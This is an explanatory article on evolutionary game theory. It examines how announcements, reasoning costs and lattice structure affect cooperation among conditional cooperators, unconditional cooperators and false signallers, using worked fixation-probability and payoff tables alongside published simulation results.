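fixation probability = 1 / (1 + q₁ + q₁q₂ + … + q₁q₂⋯q₍M−1₎).

A mutant with no advantage or disadvantage has every q equal to 1, so its chance of taking over is 1/M. In a population of 100 that is 1%, which is the benchmark for judging the other probabilities.

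The next table applies the formula to a population of 100 with r = 0.2 and β = 1. It is a worked example, not a set of results from the paper.

| Current population | Mutant | Chance of taking over, γ = 0 | Chance of taking over, γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UD | CC | 7.4% | 2.7% |
| CC | UC | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| CC | CD | 19.1% | 19.1% |
| UC | CC | 1.0% | below 0.001% |
| UC | CD | 19.1% | 10.6% |
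| UC | UD | 19.1% | 19.1% |
| CD | UD | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| UD | CD | 1.0% | below 0.001% |

All other changes have a probability below 0.001%. When γ = 0.1, a lone conditional cooperator is at a disadvantage because it bears the cost but has no one to cooperate with until others of its type arise by chance. It is still almost three times as likely as a neutral mutant to take over, because the payoff from reaching 11 is so large.

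### Why defection wins

Song and colleagues calculated the stationary distribution for r = 0.2 over a wide range of selection intensities. When selection is very weak (β up to about 0.01), each of the four strategies has a share of about 25%. As selection becomes stronger, CD takes over if there is no reasoning cost (γ = 0). With γ = 0.1, CD first becomes more common and then disappears, and UD comes to dominate. At β = 1, the shares of the two cooperative strategies reach a low peak at a small reasoning cost and disappear by about γ = 0.2.

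The worked example shows the same pattern and helps explain it. The table below gives the share of time that the population of 100 spends with each strategy, again with r = 0.2 and β = 1. The last three rows leave out some strategies.

| Strategies available | γ | UC | CC | CD | UD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0 | under 1% | 4% | 86% | 10% |
| All four | 0.1 | 2% | 7% | 17% | 74% |
| Without CD | 0.1 | 10% | 20% | – | 70% |
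| Without UC | 0.1 | – | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| Only CC and UD | 0.1 | – | almost 100% | – | almost 0% |

When reasoning is free, CD dominates because neither kind of cooperator can invade it and UD can replace it only by chance. A population of these false signallers therefore lasts, on average, until about 300 mutants have appeared, compared with about 36 for a silent population. Conditional cooperators can invade the silent population, but they soon give way to CD. False signalling makes the announcement useless, yet agents face no pressure to stop making it.

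A reasoning cost of 0.1 lets UD replace CD fairly easily and keeps CD from coming back, so the population spends most of its time silent. Conditional cooperators do invade, but a population of CC is replaced after only about 10 mutants, compared with about 110 for UD.

The rows with missing strategies show that cooperation fails because of false signallers (CD) and unguarded cooperators (UC), not because conditional cooperators (CC) are unable to spread. When the only other strategy is silent defection (UD), CC takes over and stays, because the chance of a silent defector displacing it is less than one in a billion billion. Removing only CD isn't enough to sustain cooperation, since UC still replaces CC and lets UD back in. Removing only UC isn't enough either, because CD exploits CC directly.

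Stronger selection makes it harder for conditional cooperators to get started. At β = 10, with γ = 0.1, a single conditional cooperator has only about a 0.05% chance of taking over a silent population, well below the 1% for a neutral mutant. Agents now copy strategies with higher payoffs so reliably that the mutant's strategy rarely survives long enough to spread to 11 agents. CD eventually disappears in the calculations of Song and colleagues because it needs cooperators to exploit, and they hardly ever appear. A population that contained only CC and UD would still end up cooperating, but it would take longer.

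Song and colleagues compare their result with laboratory evidence that cheap talk increases cooperation only briefly in one-shot games. The resemblance is encouraging but loose, because cooperation in the model ends when a mutant with the right strategy happens to appear and spread, whereas people in a laboratory can change their minds after one bad experience.

### Coexistence without an advantage

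Under weak selection, the population cooperates about half the time because two of the four strategies are cooperative and each strategy has a 25% share. This is not evidence that announcements work, since agents that barely respond to payoffs will produce equal shares whatever the announcements do.

Drift is change caused by chance rather than by differences in payoff. At β = 0 it is the only force, so every mutant has the same 1/M chance of taking over, and the population spends equal time with each strategy. At β = 0.01, payoffs have only a very small effect. In a population of 100, a defector that earns r more than the cooperators around it has a 1.1% chance of taking over, compared with 1% for a neutral mutant and 0.9% for a cooperator in a population of defectors.

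Announcements have no effect in a population of 100 with only UC and UD, because neither strategy responds to them. At r = 0.2 and β = 0.01, this population still spends about 45% of its time cooperating. Nearly all of the cooperation under very weak selection can therefore be explained without announcements.

The shares also depend on which strategies the modeller includes. *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation* (Song, Ogbo and colleagues, 2025) includes all eight combinations of announcement and response, and under very weak selection each has an equal share. CC's share falls from a quarter to an eighth only because the model includes more strategies.

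"Coexistence" is a slightly misleading word for these results, because the calculation assumes that the population almost always uses just one of the four strategies. A share of 25% means that everyone uses that strategy for a quarter of the time.

Drift does not fully explain the results at every low selection intensity, however. At β = 0.1, which Song and colleagues also call weak, the population of 100 with only UC and UD cooperates about 11% of the time. With all four strategies and γ = 0.1, it spends about a third of its time with UC or CC. Announcements help because they give a silent population a route to cooperation that UC alone does not provide. But they can't sustain that cooperation, and defectors still make up the population about two thirds of the time. Song and colleagues find that, at this selection intensity, UC survives at any reasoning cost, while CC disappears at around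 γ = 0.8. At such high reasoning costs, announcements contribute little to UC's survival because almost no one is left who responds to them.

Random changes of strategy, known as exploration, do not sustain cooperation either. In later work, Song and colleagues simulated well-mixed populations with exploration rates from one in 100,000 to almost one in five. Cooperation failed completely without exploration and rose only trivially with it. This was a severe test because the model adds up an agent's payoffs over all its partners, and in a well-mixed population everyone is a partner. Small differences per encounter therefore add up to very large ones, which makes selection much stronger than in the calculation with average payoffs.

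The larger set of eight strategies changes which defectors do best, but not the general result. It includes agents that stay silent and cooperate only with others who stay silent, so when everyone else is falsely announcing cooperation, these agents can use silence as a secret handshake to recognise each other. Song, Ogbo and colleagues find that unconditional defectors replace the false signallers that dominated with four strategies.

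## How local interaction lets conditional cooperators protect unconditional ones

In a well-mixed population with a reasoning cost of γ = 0.1, conditional cooperators (CC) earn more than silent defectors (UD) only once they make up over a tenth of the population, or more than 4,000 agents in a population of 40,000. If agents play with and copy only their four neighbours, two adjacent conditional cooperators are enough for the strategy to start spreading. This is partly because of network reciprocity, the clustering that can help cooperators survive even when nobody announces anything.

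### Clusters without announcements

In 1992, Nowak and May showed that cooperators can survive a prisoner's dilemma on a grid without recognising anyone, remembering anything or responding to any message. *Spatial Games* (Nowak, 2006) explains how. Each cell of a square grid holds a cooperator or a defector, which plays against its eight neighbours. Two cooperators get 1 point each, a defector gets T points from a cooperator (T > 1), and all other payoffs are zero or negligible. All cells then update at the same time, each copying the strategy of the highest scorer among itself and its neighbours.

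A lone cooperator scores nothing and disappears at once. But in a square block of nine cooperators, the one in the middle scores 8, those in the middle of each side score 5, and those at the corners score 3. The best-placed defector outside the block touches three cooperators and scores 3T. If T is below 5/3, the defector scores less than the cooperators in the middle of each side, so the block grows along its sides.

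Defectors also lose their advantage when their neighbours copy them. A lone defector among cooperators scores 8T, more than anyone near it, so all eight neighbours switch to defection. The first defector then has no cooperators left to exploit and scores almost nothing. When T is between 8/5 and 5/3, clusters of cooperators and defectors keep growing, colliding and breaking up, and from most starting patterns the share of cooperators settles at about 30%.

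In that range, cooperators advance along straight boundaries and retreat along irregular ones, so the amount of randomness in copying matters. In *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*, Szabó and Tőke let each agent pick one neighbour at random and copy it with a probability given by the Fermi function. Cooperators and defectors still coexisted, but over a narrower range of temptations, because cooperators could no longer advance along straight lines.

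Hauert and Szabó (2005), in *Game theory and physics*, measured how well clustering can sustain cooperation in the donation game. They used four neighbours, Fermi copying and a selection intensity of β = 10, as Song and colleagues later did for their lattice. Cooperators survived only when the dilemma strength r was below about 0.0211, which means that the benefit of helping had to be more than 48 times its cost. Just below this threshold, cooperators lived in small scattered clusters that drifted, merged, split and sometimes vanished.

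Cooperators can also do well without a grid. When Hauert and Szabó gave each agent four fixed partners drawn at random from the whole population, cooperators did significantly better than on the square lattice. Some randomness in copying helps too. Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki, in *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices*, found that cooperators on the four-neighbour grid could withstand the most temptation at an intermediate selection intensity, equivalent to a β of about 3. They could withstand almost none when agents nearly always copied the strategy with the higher payoff, or when copying was almost random.

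### The rule b/c > k and when it holds

A well-known formula appears to give a threshold that is much easier to meet. *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, 2006) found that selection favours cooperation on a network if b/c > k, where k is the number of neighbours each agent has. "Favours" means that a single cooperator in a population of N agents has more than a 1/N chance of taking over, while a single defector has less.

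The rule was derived for large populations under weak selection and death–birth updating. In this procedure, a randomly chosen agent dies and its neighbours compete to fill the empty place, with higher payoffs improving their chances.

Ohtsuki and colleagues explain the rule intuitively by considering a cooperator and a defector that compete for the same empty place. Because strategies spread to adjacent places, cooperators tend to live near other cooperators. Among its k − 1 other neighbours, the cooperator has on average one more cooperator than the defector does, and that extra neighbour is worth b. The cooperator also pays c for each of its k neighbours, while the defector pays nothing, so the cooperator has the higher payoff if b is greater than kc. This derivation relied on an approximation, but *Sharp benefit-to-cost rules for the evolution of cooperation on regular graphs* (2011)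 later rigorously proved the rule for large networks in which everyone has the same number of neighbours.

The result depends on how strategies spread. The table gives the weak-selection conditions for four procedures, along with their equivalents in terms of the dilemma strength r for agents with four neighbours.

| Procedure | How a strategy spreads | Selection favours cooperation if | With k = 4 |
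|---|---|---|---|
| Death–birth | Neighbours compete for a place that a death has left empty | b/c > k | r < 1/3 |
| Imitation | An agent keeps its strategy or copies any neighbour, in proportion to payoffs | b/c > k + 2 | r < 1/5 |
| Birth–death | An agent with a high payoff reproduces and replaces a random neighbour | Never | Never |
| Pairwise comparison | An agent compares itself with one neighbour and uses the Fermi function | Never | Never |

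Ohtsuki and Nowak showed in *The Replicator Equation on Graphs* that the last two procedures lead to the same behaviour under weak selection. In both, the competing cooperator and defector are neighbours. The cooperator still has one more cooperator than the defector among its other neighbours, but the defector also has the competing cooperator as a neighbour. Both therefore receive equal help, but only the cooperator gives up payoff to help others.

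Song and colleagues use pairwise comparison, so the rule b/c > k does not apply to their lattice. At r = 0.2, b/c is 6 and each agent has four neighbours, so the rule would wrongly predict that cooperation does well without announcements. This r is more than nine times the highest value at which Hauert and Szabó found any cooperators. The "never" does not carry over exactly to this lattice either, because selection there is strong, and cooperators do survive when r is very small.

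### The lattice model

Song and colleagues place their four strategies on a square grid of 200 × 200 agents. Opposite edges of the grid join up, so every agent has exactly four neighbours. Each agent starts with one of the four strategies, chosen at random with equal probability. The simulation then repeats these steps:

1. Pick an agent at random.
2. With probability 10⁻⁵, give it a random strategy.
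3. Otherwise, pick one of its four neighbours at random. Add up what each of the two earns from playing with all four of its own neighbours.
4. Let the agent copy the neighbour's strategy with the probability that the Fermi function gives for the difference between these totals, with β = 10.

One time step consists of 40,000 such updates, so each agent gets one chance to change per step on average. Song and colleagues ran the simulation for 30,000 steps and averaged the results over the last 3,000. They also used grids of up to 800 × 800 agents for some combinations of r and γ near the boundaries between outcomes.

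Agents compare their totals over four encounters, so small differences add up. An agent that saves a reasoning cost of 0.1 in each encounter ends up 0.4 ahead, and a neighbour that compares itself with this agent copies it about 98% of the time.

### What agents earn beside their neighbours

The next table shows what happens when one agent has a different strategy from everyone around it. Its values are calculated from the payoff matrix for r = 0.2 and γ = 0.1, not from simulations.

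| Lone agent | Everyone else | Lone agent's total | Total of each of its neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| UD | UC | 4 × 1.2 = 4.8 | 3 × 1 − 0.2 = 2.8 |
| UD | CC | 0 | 3 × 0.9 − 0.1 = 2.6 |
| CD | CC | 4 × 1.1 = 4.4 | 3 × 0.9 − 0.3 = 2.4 |
| UD | CD | 0 | 4 × (−0.1) = −0.4 |
| UC | CC | 4 × 1 = 4 | 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 |
| CC | UD | 4 × (−0.1) = −0.4 | 0 |
| UC | UD | 4 × (−0.2) = −0.8 | 1.2 |

A silent defector among unconditional cooperators earns 4.8 while its neighbours earn 2.8, so they copy it almost every time they compare payoffs. Among conditional cooperators, the same defector earns nothing, while its neighbours earn 2.6 and have only about a five in a trillion chance of copying it. A false signaller (CD), which announces cooperation and then defects, still earns 4.4 among conditional cooperators.

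Whether unconditional cooperators gain ground against defectors depends heavily on the shape of the boundary between them. Cooperators advance along a straight edge even at r = 0.2, because each UD touches one UC and earns 1.2, while the UC facing it has three cooperating neighbours and earns 2.8. But a defector that pushes into their territory and touches three of them earns 3.6, more than they do. Random copying keeps producing such irregularities in the boundary. A silent defector earns nothing from conditional cooperators, however many of them it touches.

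Conditional cooperators can also protect unconditional ones by being mixed in with them. If two of a defector's four neighbours are UC and two are CC, its total payoff drops from 4.8 to 2.4. If everyone else nearby cooperates, the two UC earn 2.8 each and the two CC earn 2.6 each, so the defector is now the one likely to switch.

### Why two are enough

A lone CC among silent defectors earns −4γ. If one of its neighbours is also CC, it earns 1 − γ from that neighbour and −γ from each of the other three, or 1 − 4γ in total. The defectors around the pair earn nothing, so the pair does better if γ is below 0.25. At γ = 0.1, each member of the pair earns 0.6, and a defector that compares itself with one of them copies it 99.8% of the time.

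The same condition matters for larger patches, because a defector that switches to CC at a straight edge usually starts with only one CC neighbour. It then does better than the defectors beside it only if γ is below 0.25. As in a well-mixed population, the condition doesn't depend on r.

When r = 0.2, unconditional cooperators can't start from an adjacent pair, because each of the two earns 1 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.4, while each defector next to them earns 1.2. They need a more compact group, such as a square block of four, in which each cooperator earns 2 − 2 × 0.2 = 1.6, more than the defectors at the block's edge.

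Two conditional cooperators (CCs) must still end up next to each other. On a grid full of silent defectors, random changes of strategy would produce a new CC about once every ten steps. With γ = 0.1, each has roughly a 1.8% chance of being copied by a neighbour before it switches back to UD. A new pair therefore forms about once every 550 steps, or around 50 times over a full simulation. With γ = 0.2, new pairs would appear only about once every 30,000 steps, so conditional cooperation depends mainly on clusters that already exist.

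This route to cooperation requires both local play and local copying. When a neighbour copies a CC, the two end up side by side, and local play lets them benefit from that. If agents played with neighbours but copied anyone in the population, each new CC would appear at a random place. On average it would have enough CC neighbours to cover its reasoning cost only if CC already made up more than a share γ of the population. If agents copied neighbours but played with anyone, the same threshold would apply, because neighbouring CC would meet no more often than any other pair.

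### The cycle that includes unconditional cooperators

Song and colleagues trace the survival of unconditional cooperators to cyclic dominance, a rock-paper-scissors relation in which conditional cooperators displace unconditional defectors, unconditional cooperators displace conditional cooperators, and unconditional defectors displace unconditional cooperators. On the lattice, different patches can be at different stages of this cycle at the same time, whereas a well-mixed population can only go through it as a whole. While unconditional defectors spread through one patch of unconditional cooperators, conditional cooperators can be replacing defectors elsewhere. A strategy that loses one patch therefore doesn't have to start again from a single mutant.

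A similar cycle appears in models where some cooperators give up some of their payoff to punish defectors. The review *Cyclic dominance in evolutionary games* (2014) describes structured populations in which punishers displace defectors, defectors displace ordinary cooperators, and ordinary cooperators displace punishers. In both cycles, some cooperators give up payoff to defend against defectors, and other cooperators benefit from that defence without contributing to it.

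### The cycle that includes false signallers

At r = 0.2, a second cycle can form among CC, UD and CD. False signallers displace conditional cooperators, silent defectors displace false signallers, and conditional cooperators displace silent defectors.

When describing this cycle, Song and colleagues write that "UD replaces UC", but they almost certainly mean that UD replaces CD. UC isn't one of the three strategies in the cycle, and the payoffs support the correction, since silent defectors do better than false signallers who have nobody left to deceive. They describe this step correctly in their follow-up model with all eight strategies.

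The cycle therefore needs a positive reasoning cost. If γ = 0, UD has no advantage over CD, and conditional cooperators gain nothing from refusing to cooperate with silent defectors. The only defectors they face announce cooperation, so they are in effect playing an ordinary prisoner's dilemma on a grid, and Hauert and Szabó's threshold of 0.0211 should apply. This fits the simulations, in which CC coexists with CD at γ = 0 only when r is no more than about 0.02.

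A positive γ helps conditional cooperators against false signallers only indirectly, since both bear it. It allows silent defectors to displace the false signallers, and conditional cooperators can then displace the silent defectors.

UC and CD compete to spread into areas where conditional cooperators have replaced silent defectors. The population follows the first cycle if UC takes over these areas and the second if CD does. A higher reasoning cost favours UC, which doesn't incur it, and gives silent defectors a larger advantage over false signallers.

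### Which strategies survive

The table shows which strategies Song and colleagues found at the end of their simulations. The boundaries are approximate.

| Dilemma strength | Reasoning cost γ | Surviving strategies |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0.2 | 0 | CD dominates |
| r = 0.2 | Up to 0.14 | CC, UD and CD |
| r = 0.2 | 0.14 to 0.16 | All four |
| r = 0.2 | 0.16 to 0.26 | UC, CC and UD |
| r = 0.2 | 0.27 and above | UD dominates |
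| r = 0.02 | 0 | CC and CD |
| r = 0.02 | Up to 0.02 | All four |
| r = 0.02 | 0.02 to 0.22 | UC, CC and UD |
| r = 0.02 | Above 0.22 | UC and UD |

At r = 0.2, conditional cooperators therefore keep unconditional ones alive only when the cost γ is between about 0.14 and 0.26. At lower costs, conditional cooperators survive but unconditional ones don't. Song and colleagues show this for γ = 0.1, where unconditional cooperators gradually die out and the other three strategies end up about equally common. At γ = 0.15, both cycles operate and all four strategies survive in similar numbers. At γ = 0.2, silent defectors quickly replace the false signallers, leaving only the first cycle.

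Conditional cooperation disappears close to γ = 0.25, the value at which a pair of conditional cooperators stops earning more than the defectors around it. The pair calculation can't predict the exact boundary because it ignores larger groups and mixed neighbourhoods. At r = 0.02, conditional cooperators die out at a slightly lower value, about γ = 0.22.

When the dilemma is stronger than this, CC can still persist alongside UD and CD, and sometimes UC, over a wide range of reasoning costs. Conditional cooperators displace silent defectors just as easily when r is high, which is probably why they persist so well.

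Cooperators can survive even when most agents are defectors. When three strategies are about equally common at r = 0.2 and γ = 0.1, two thirds of the agents are defectors and half of those announcing cooperation are lying. In the follow-up by Song and colleagues, a map of the four-strategy model shows high cooperation mainly in weaker dilemmas, and cooperation declines rapidly once r exceeds about 0.15.

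In the follow-up, at r = 0.2 and with all eight strategies available from the start, UC, CC and UD still form a cycle at γ = 0.18. The cycle among CC, UD and CD appears at γ = 0.1, where it keeps cooperation low.

### In what sense conditional cooperators are a catalyst

Song and colleagues call conditional cooperators (CC) a catalyst for unconditional cooperators (UC). At r = 0.2, unconditional cooperators rarely replace silent defectors (UD) directly, and their gains seldom last, because they need a compact group and lose wherever its edge becomes irregular. Conditional cooperators can displace the defectors first, and unconditional cooperators can then replace the conditional ones.

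The best evidence that conditional cooperators (CC) protect unconditional ones (UC) comes from comparing cases with and without CC. At r = 0.2, UC depends on CC to survive: both disappear once γ, the cost of responding to announcements, is too high, and silent defectors take over the grid. At r = 0.02, a weaker dilemma, UC survives without CC, as expected from Hauert and Szabó's threshold, but has a larger share when CC is present. UC is the most common strategy when γ is around 0.02 or less, and its share declines as γ rises.

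Conditional cooperators can also have a large effect when they are rare. With r = 0.02 and γ = 0.1, they nearly die out but repeatedly surge, while unconditional cooperators remain widespread and defectors survive only in small clusters.

Unlike a chemical catalyst, conditional cooperators are used up, because unconditional cooperators replace them after they have made room. The population therefore needs new conditional cooperators. Some come from clusters still spreading into defectors' territory. In the case with r = 0.02 and γ = 0.1, Song and colleagues attribute the supply to mutation. With 40,000 agents and a mutation rate of 10⁻⁵, a random change of strategy occurs about once every two or three steps, and roughly a quarter of these changes produce a new conditional cooperator.

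## Which assumptions the lattice result depends on

At r = 0.2 and a low reasoning cost, conditional cooperators (CC) survive on the lattice only because silent defectors (UD) keep displacing the false signallers (CD) that exploit them. Silent defectors can do this because false signallers incur the reasoning cost γ and they don't. Sending the message doesn't itself reduce any agent's payoff, but a defector that announces cooperation first earns γ less than one that stays silent, so its announcement is not strictly cheap talk in this model.

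### Who pays the reasoning cost

Song and colleagues justify γ on the grounds that deception takes thought. But a false signaller needs no more thought than an unconditional cooperator (UC), which is exempt from γ. Both announce that they will cooperate and then treat every partner the same way, the false signaller by defecting and UC by cooperating. In their later study of exploration, Song and colleagues write the rule as a formula, under which a strategy is exempt only if its announcement matches its action towards every partner. An agent that stays silent and helps everybody is therefore also subject to γ, although it ignores its partner's message and gains nothing by hiding its intentions.

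The table gives the payoff advantage per encounter that drives three steps of the two cycles, calculated from the payoff matrix. It shows that these advantages depend heavily on who bears the cost.

| Who pays γ | CD over CC | UD over CD, with nobody to deceive | UC over CC, when everyone announces |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC and CD (the published model) | r | γ | γ |
| Nobody | r | 0 | 0 |
| Only CC | r + γ | 0 | γ |
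| Only CD | r − γ | γ | 0 |

Suppose that γ is deducted only from CC's payoff, because reading a partner's message takes effort and telling the same lie every time does not. The predictions that follow are reasoned from the payoffs, not simulated. False signallers (CD) now earn exactly as much as silent defectors (UD) against UC, CD and UD, and 1 + r more against CC. Silent defectors therefore no longer reliably displace false signallers and can spread through them only by chance. The three steps of the cycle among UC, CC and UD are still possible, but false signallers can exploit UC just as effectively as silent defectors can, and CC can't then displace them. At r = 0.2, false signallers should therefore take over most of the grid at any value of γ. Patches of silent defectors might form by drift, and CC could spread through those patches until false signallers displaced it.

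The simulations at γ = 0, where defection wins once r exceeds about 0.02, support this.

If only CD bears the cost γ, false signalling stops being profitable once γ exceeds r, just as a person who minds breaking a promise enough will keep it. Cooperation then doesn't need a lattice. In the worked example, a well-mixed population of 100 with r = 0.2, β = 1 and γ = 0.25 for CD alone would spend about 88% of its time cooperating. When CC bears the cost as well, the cooperative strategies have disappeared by γ = 0.2.

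In the exploration study, unconditional cooperators do best at a moderate γ. Song and colleagues interpret the cost as a filter, high enough to remove agents that signal and defect but low enough to leave some conditional cooperators. The table suggests that this filtering depends on γ falling on false signallers and not on silent defectors. A cost that fell only on conditional cooperators would filter out those cooperators instead. In their first paper, Song and colleagues noted that varying the costs might change the dynamics, but they left this to future work.

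### The lattice without announcements

Some cooperation would survive on the lattice without announcements. Song and colleagues take their baseline from simulations in which γ is so high that CC and CD die out, leaving UC and UD to play an ordinary donation game. This is a reasonable substitute for a simulation without announcements, because CC would never see one and would always defect, so the population would again consist of cooperators and defectors.

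In this baseline, unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors coexist at r = 0.02, and defectors take over at r = 0.2, as Hauert and Szabó's threshold of about 0.0211 would predict. Some of the cooperation at r = 0.02 would therefore exist without announcements, while all of it at r = 0.2 depends on them. With announcements and a suitable γ, unconditional cooperators persist up to an r of around 0.25, which reduces the benefit they need from about 48 times the cost to about 5 times.

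That is a large effect, but its size depends on how agents copy. Under death–birth updating, where neighbours compete for an empty place, weak selection already favours cooperation on a four-neighbour lattice when r is below 1/3, so announcements would add much less there. *Evolution of cooperation under a generalized death-birth process* (2023) examines some rules between the two kinds by giving weight to the payoff of the agent that might be replaced. The more weight this payoff gets, the higher b/c has to be on the lattice before selection favours cooperation.

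*How evolution affects network reciprocity in Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) compares a wider range of copying rules. Network structure affected cooperation under every rule except the voter model, in which agents copy neighbours regardless of payoff. The Fermi rule with strong selection gave results close to those of proportional imitation, where the chance of copying rises linearly with the payoff difference. Death–birth updating resembled a rule under which agents always copy their most successful neighbour. The baseline of 0.0211 therefore applies to agents that compare themselves with one neighbour at a time, not to lattices in general.

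### Four more strategies

The original model used four of the eight possible strategies. Song, Ogbo and colleagues added the other four, all of which have γ subtracted from their payoffs. The first letter of each strategy's label shows whether the agent announces (A) or not (N). The second letter shows whether it cooperates (C) or defects (D) with partners who announce, and the third shows the same for partners who stay silent.

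| Added strategy | Announces? | Cooperates with |
|---|---|---|
| NCC | No | Everyone |
| NCD | No | Only partners who announce |
| NDC | No | Only partners who stay silent |
| ADC | Yes | Only partners who stay silent |

In their first paper, Song and colleagues expected that more strategies would complicate the dynamics "without altering the main result", because CC would keep its place in the cycle with UC and UD. They were partly right. With more strategies, announcements still fail to sustain cooperation in well-mixed populations under strong selection and still help on the lattice. But the lattice now supports high cooperation up to an r of about 0.3, where the benefit of helping is only a little over four times its cost, and cooperation often arises by a different route.

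| Dilemma strength | Reasoning cost γ | Outcome with all eight strategies |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0.02 | 0.02 | Every strategy except NCC survives |
| r = 0.02 | 0.06 | UC, CC, NDC and UD survive in a cycle |
| r = 0.02 | 0.15 | Only UC and UD survive |
| r = 0.2 | 0.02 | Seven strategies coexist, with fairly high cooperation |
| r = 0.2 | 0.1 | CC, UD and CD form a cycle, with low cooperation |
| r = 0.2 | 0.18 | UC, CC and UD form a cycle, and cooperation dominates |
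| r = 0.2 | Above 0.25 | Cooperation collapses |

NDC drives the new cycle at r = 0.02 and γ = 0.06. It displaces UC, UD displaces NDC, CC displaces UD, and UC displaces CC. An NDC agent defects against anyone who announces, so it exploits unconditional cooperators, who announce. Unlike a silent defector, it cooperates with other NDC agents. On a straight boundary between NDC and UC, an NDC agent with one UC neighbor and three NDC neighbors earns 0.96 + 3 × 0.94 = 3.78, while the UC agent facing it earns 2.98. A silent defector in the same position earns 1.02.

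NDC has little protection against UD, because both are silent and NDC cooperates with silent partners. It earns r + γ less than UD in every encounter. When payoffs are rescaled so that mutual cooperation between NDC agents is worth 1, the game between NDC and UD is a donation game with a dilemma strength of about 0.085. This is four times the highest level at which clustering alone can sustain cooperation. UC, at r = 0.02, is just below that level.

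At r = 0.2, cooperation falls as γ increases, then recovers, and finally collapses. Song, Ogbo and colleagues describe a valley of low cooperation between about γ = 0.08 and γ = 0.2, where false signallers thrive. The upper end can't be exact, because cooperation dominates in their own example at γ = 0.18. The valley matters for tuning γ because an increase from 0.02 to 0.1 reduces cooperation.

The payoffs suggest why cooperation does well at values of γ below the valley. When false signallers (CD) are common, silence can serve as a secret handshake between NDC agents. Two adjacent NDC agents surrounded by CD each earn 1 − 4γ, while no false signaller earns more than −4γ, so NDC can spread through CD even at γ = 0. Silent defectors (UD) then exploit NDC, CC displaces UD, and CD exploits CC, completing a cycle that doesn't require a charge for lying. As γ rises, UD displaces CD more quickly.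 When no cooperators are near either agent, a CD agent that compares itself with a UD neighbour switches 69% of the time at γ = 0.02 and 98% of the time at γ = 0.1. This leaves NDC less opportunity to spread, which may create the valley. Song, Ogbo and colleagues don't describe this cycle, so it remains a conjecture about their simulations.

If it is right, the objection to the reasoning cost is weaker than it looked with four strategies. Even if γ were subtracted from the payoffs of CC and NDC but not from those of false signallers, a pair of NDC agents would earn more than the false signallers around it whenever γ was below 0.25.

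At γ = 0.02 and r = 0.02, Song, Ogbo and colleagues also found ADC and NCD coexisting and cooperating. Each of these strategies defects against its own kind and helps the other, so together they would do best alternating in a chessboard pattern. In a model where strategies evolve, an announcement is a signal that agents respond to, and it means "I will cooperate" only while enough of the agents that send it do cooperate.

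Song, Ogbo and colleagues conclude that their earlier model mischaracterised the mechanism and that the cycle driven by NDC is the true catalyst of cooperation. This seems too strong, because CC displaces silent defectors in the new cycle, as it did in the old one. They also show the new cycle only at r = 0.02, and the original cycle reappears at r = 0.2. Their mathematical analysis can't settle the question because it assumes extremely weak selection and treats CC and NDC as interchangeable.

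The exploration study, which has three of the same authors, even calls NDC parasitic and attributes the collapse of cooperation at the end of each cycle to it. Both descriptions can be true because NDC harms unconditional cooperators but also displaces false signallers, so its effect depends on which of the two is more common.

Eight strategies are a small set, since agents have only one possible message. Abolhasani and colleagues ran their model with 100 signals and no reasoning cost on a 40 × 40 lattice. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation became more common than in the well-mixed version, and mutual defection less common. Signals also stayed useful for longer, in patches, because neighbours tended to respond to them in the same way. This is evidence from a different model that local structure can help without a penalty for lying. But both the lattice and well-mixed populations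 had signals, so ordinary clustering may explain part of the increase in cooperation.

### Exploration and the shape of the network

Using all eight strategies, Song and colleagues varied the rate of exploration, or random changes of strategy, on several kinds of network with 2,500 agents each. They drew r and γ at random between 0 and 0.3 and averaged the results.

Without exploration, most runs ended in either full cooperation or full defection, because a population this small can easily lose a strategy by chance. Cooperation was highest when about one update in a thousand was a random choice (an exploration rate of 10⁻³). This held on the square lattice, small-world networks (mostly local links with a few long-range ones) and random networks, all with an average of four neighbours per agent. At higher rates, cooperation fell, then rose again towards 50%. Agents that pick strategies at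 random cooperate about half the time, so the second rise doesn't show that announcements work.

To see why a moderate rate works best, Song and colleagues started populations from universal silent defection at r = 0.02 and γ = 0.1. At a rate of 10⁻⁵, the population kept defecting silently. At 10⁻⁴, it went through long cycles in which cooperation surged, collapsed and took a long time to surge again. At 10⁻² and above, new strategies appeared everywhere at once and broke up groups of cooperators before they could grow. A rate of 10⁻³ shortened the wait without damaging the groups much. On the lattice, CC formed a shell around these groups, facing the defectors, with UC and NDC inside.

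Low exploration rates probably do worse partly because of the network's size. In a lattice of 2,500 silent defectors with a rate of 10⁻⁵, a new CC appears about once every 320 steps. At γ = 0.1, it has a 1.8% chance of being copied before it switches back, so an adjacent pair forms only about once every 18,000 steps, and the simulations lasted 30,000 steps. A lattice with 16 times as many agents would produce pairs 16 times as often at the same exploration rate, so a very low rate might do less harm. The optimum of 10⁻³ is best read as a result for networks of this size, averaged over this range of dilemmas.

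Exploration also can't sustain cooperation when the dilemma is too strong, or when γ is so high that conditional strategies die out. It hardly helps in well-mixed populations.

Scale-free networks, where a few hubs have very many links and most agents have few, gave the opposite result. Cooperation was nearly perfect without exploration and fell steadily as exploration increased. Song and colleagues suggest that random changes of strategy undermine cooperative hubs. *How evolution affects network reciprocity in Prisoner's Dilemma* similarly reports that groups of players around hubs became less stable under the Fermi rule, because the rule lets agents copy a less successful neighbour by mistake.

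It is unclear how much announcements contribute to cooperation on these networks, because cooperative hubs would have an advantage even without messages. Payoffs add up over all of an agent's links, so a hub surrounded by cooperators earns far more than its neighbours, and they copy it. Song and colleagues attribute the high cooperation partly to the network's own strong reciprocity. If agents compared average payoffs per link instead of totals, hubs would lose much of their advantage.

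None of these simulations includes noise in the messages, which is different from exploration. A small calculation suggests that a few missed announcements would not stop CC from spreading. Suppose an agent fails to notice 5% of announcements and treats those partners as silent. Two CC agents then earn 0.95 − γ from each other on average instead of 1 − γ, and a pair among silent defectors still does better than its neighbours if γ is below about 0.24. This calculation covers only the start of a cluster, so simulations would be needed to find out whether errors upset the later stages of the cycles.

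### Learning without copying

All of these models assume that agents can see how well a neighbour is doing and copy its whole strategy. *Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties* (2018) questions whether this assumption makes sense for people and organisations, and notes that imitation can be counterproductive on networks where agents have different numbers of neighbours. A strategy that works for an agent with many neighbours may not work for an agent with two.

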